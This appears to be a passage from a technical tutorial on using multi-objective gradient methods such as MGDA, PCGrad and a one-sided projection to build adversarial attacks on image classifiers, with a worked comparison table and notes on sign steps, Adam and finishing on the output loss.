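The shortest weighted average of the gradients has a non-negative dot product with each of them. If this average is zero, the point is Pareto stationary and the algorithm stops. *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018) applied the method to deep networks and introduced an approximation that needs only one backward pass. The approximation suits tasks that share most of a network and separate near its output. Layer losses branch off at every depth, so it would probably save much less computation for them.

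MGDA works poorly when gradients vanish. If the output gradient has length 0.001 and a perpendicular layer gradient has length 1, the shortest average gives the output gradient 99.9999% of the weight, so the step is almost exactly the output gradient. If any gradient is exactly zero, the step is zero. Normalizing the gradients first solves the problem for small gradients, but the tester has to leave out any that are zero.

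Quinton and Rey saw a similar weakness in training. They treated the loss of each training image as a separate objective and trained small classifiers on 1,024 images. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, MGDA reached a test accuracy of 41.7% and PCGrad 49.1%, compared with 69.6% for the plain average. They attribute MGDA's result to its sensitivity to small gradients. Their method, UPGrad, projects each gradient onto the set of directions that don't conflict with any of the gradients, then averages the results, so a small gradient can't shrink the whole step. It reached 69.7%.

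The tester only needs the output to change, so a one-sided projection suits an attack better than protecting every layer equally. The tester leaves the output gradient unchanged and applies the PCGrad formula only to the layer gradients that conflict with it. To first order, none of the corrected gradients can then lower the output deviation.

The table compares how fast each loss changes along a step of length 1 under these methods, for $g_1=(1,0)$ and $g_2=(-1.5,2.6)$. The first loss is the output deviation.

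| Step | Output deviation | Layer deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Output gradient alone | +1.00 | −1.50 |
| Plain sum | −0.19 | +2.83 |
| Sum of normalized gradients | +0.50 | +1.50 |
| One-sided projection | +0.36 | +1.89 |
| PCGrad | +0.24 | +2.16 |
| MGDA | +0.72 | +0.72 |

If the output gradient is reliable, following it alone gives the largest immediate increase in the output loss. The other methods increase this loss less at first, but moving the layer activations may lead to a steeper region.

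These guarantees apply to plain gradient steps. Sign steps change the direction and can reintroduce the conflict. For example, if the output gradient is $(-5,1)$ and the projected direction is $(0.1,1)$, their dot product is $+0.5$. Taking signs changes the step to $(1,1)$ and the dot product to $-4$. Adam can cause the same problem because it rescales each pixel separately. The tester should compute $q$ for the step the attack actually takes, including any clipping.

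Projection also can't control which maximum the search reaches. Hu and colleagues prove that following non-conflicting directions that are weighted averages of the gradients leads to Pareto stationarity under standard smoothness conditions. But every point on the circle in the two-layer example is Pareto stationary once the budget has removed the outward component. An attack that applied PCGrad or MGDA to the sideways gradients would therefore stop as soon as it reached the circle, regardless of the output deviation there.

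### Finishing on the output loss

On the circle, the remedy is to finish the search using the output deviation alone. The search on the product loss stops at the diagonal, but the output loss still has a sideways slope of 3 there and leads to the maximum of 4. This final stage needs no new weights and takes no more computation per step than an ordinary output attack.

Ma and colleagues tested the order of their attack's stages against the adversarial interpolation defense. The attack succeeded on 45.18% of the images when it finished on the full margin, on 44.53% without that stage, and on 43.17% when the full margin came first. The differences are small, but they favour exploring with the partial losses before finishing with the full margin.

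The last stage only helps if the output gradient has become usable by then. If it is still zero or inaccurate after the layer stage, the tester can try another layer or another starting point. With Adam, the tester should reset the running averages at the switch so they don't carry over the combined loss's larger gradients.
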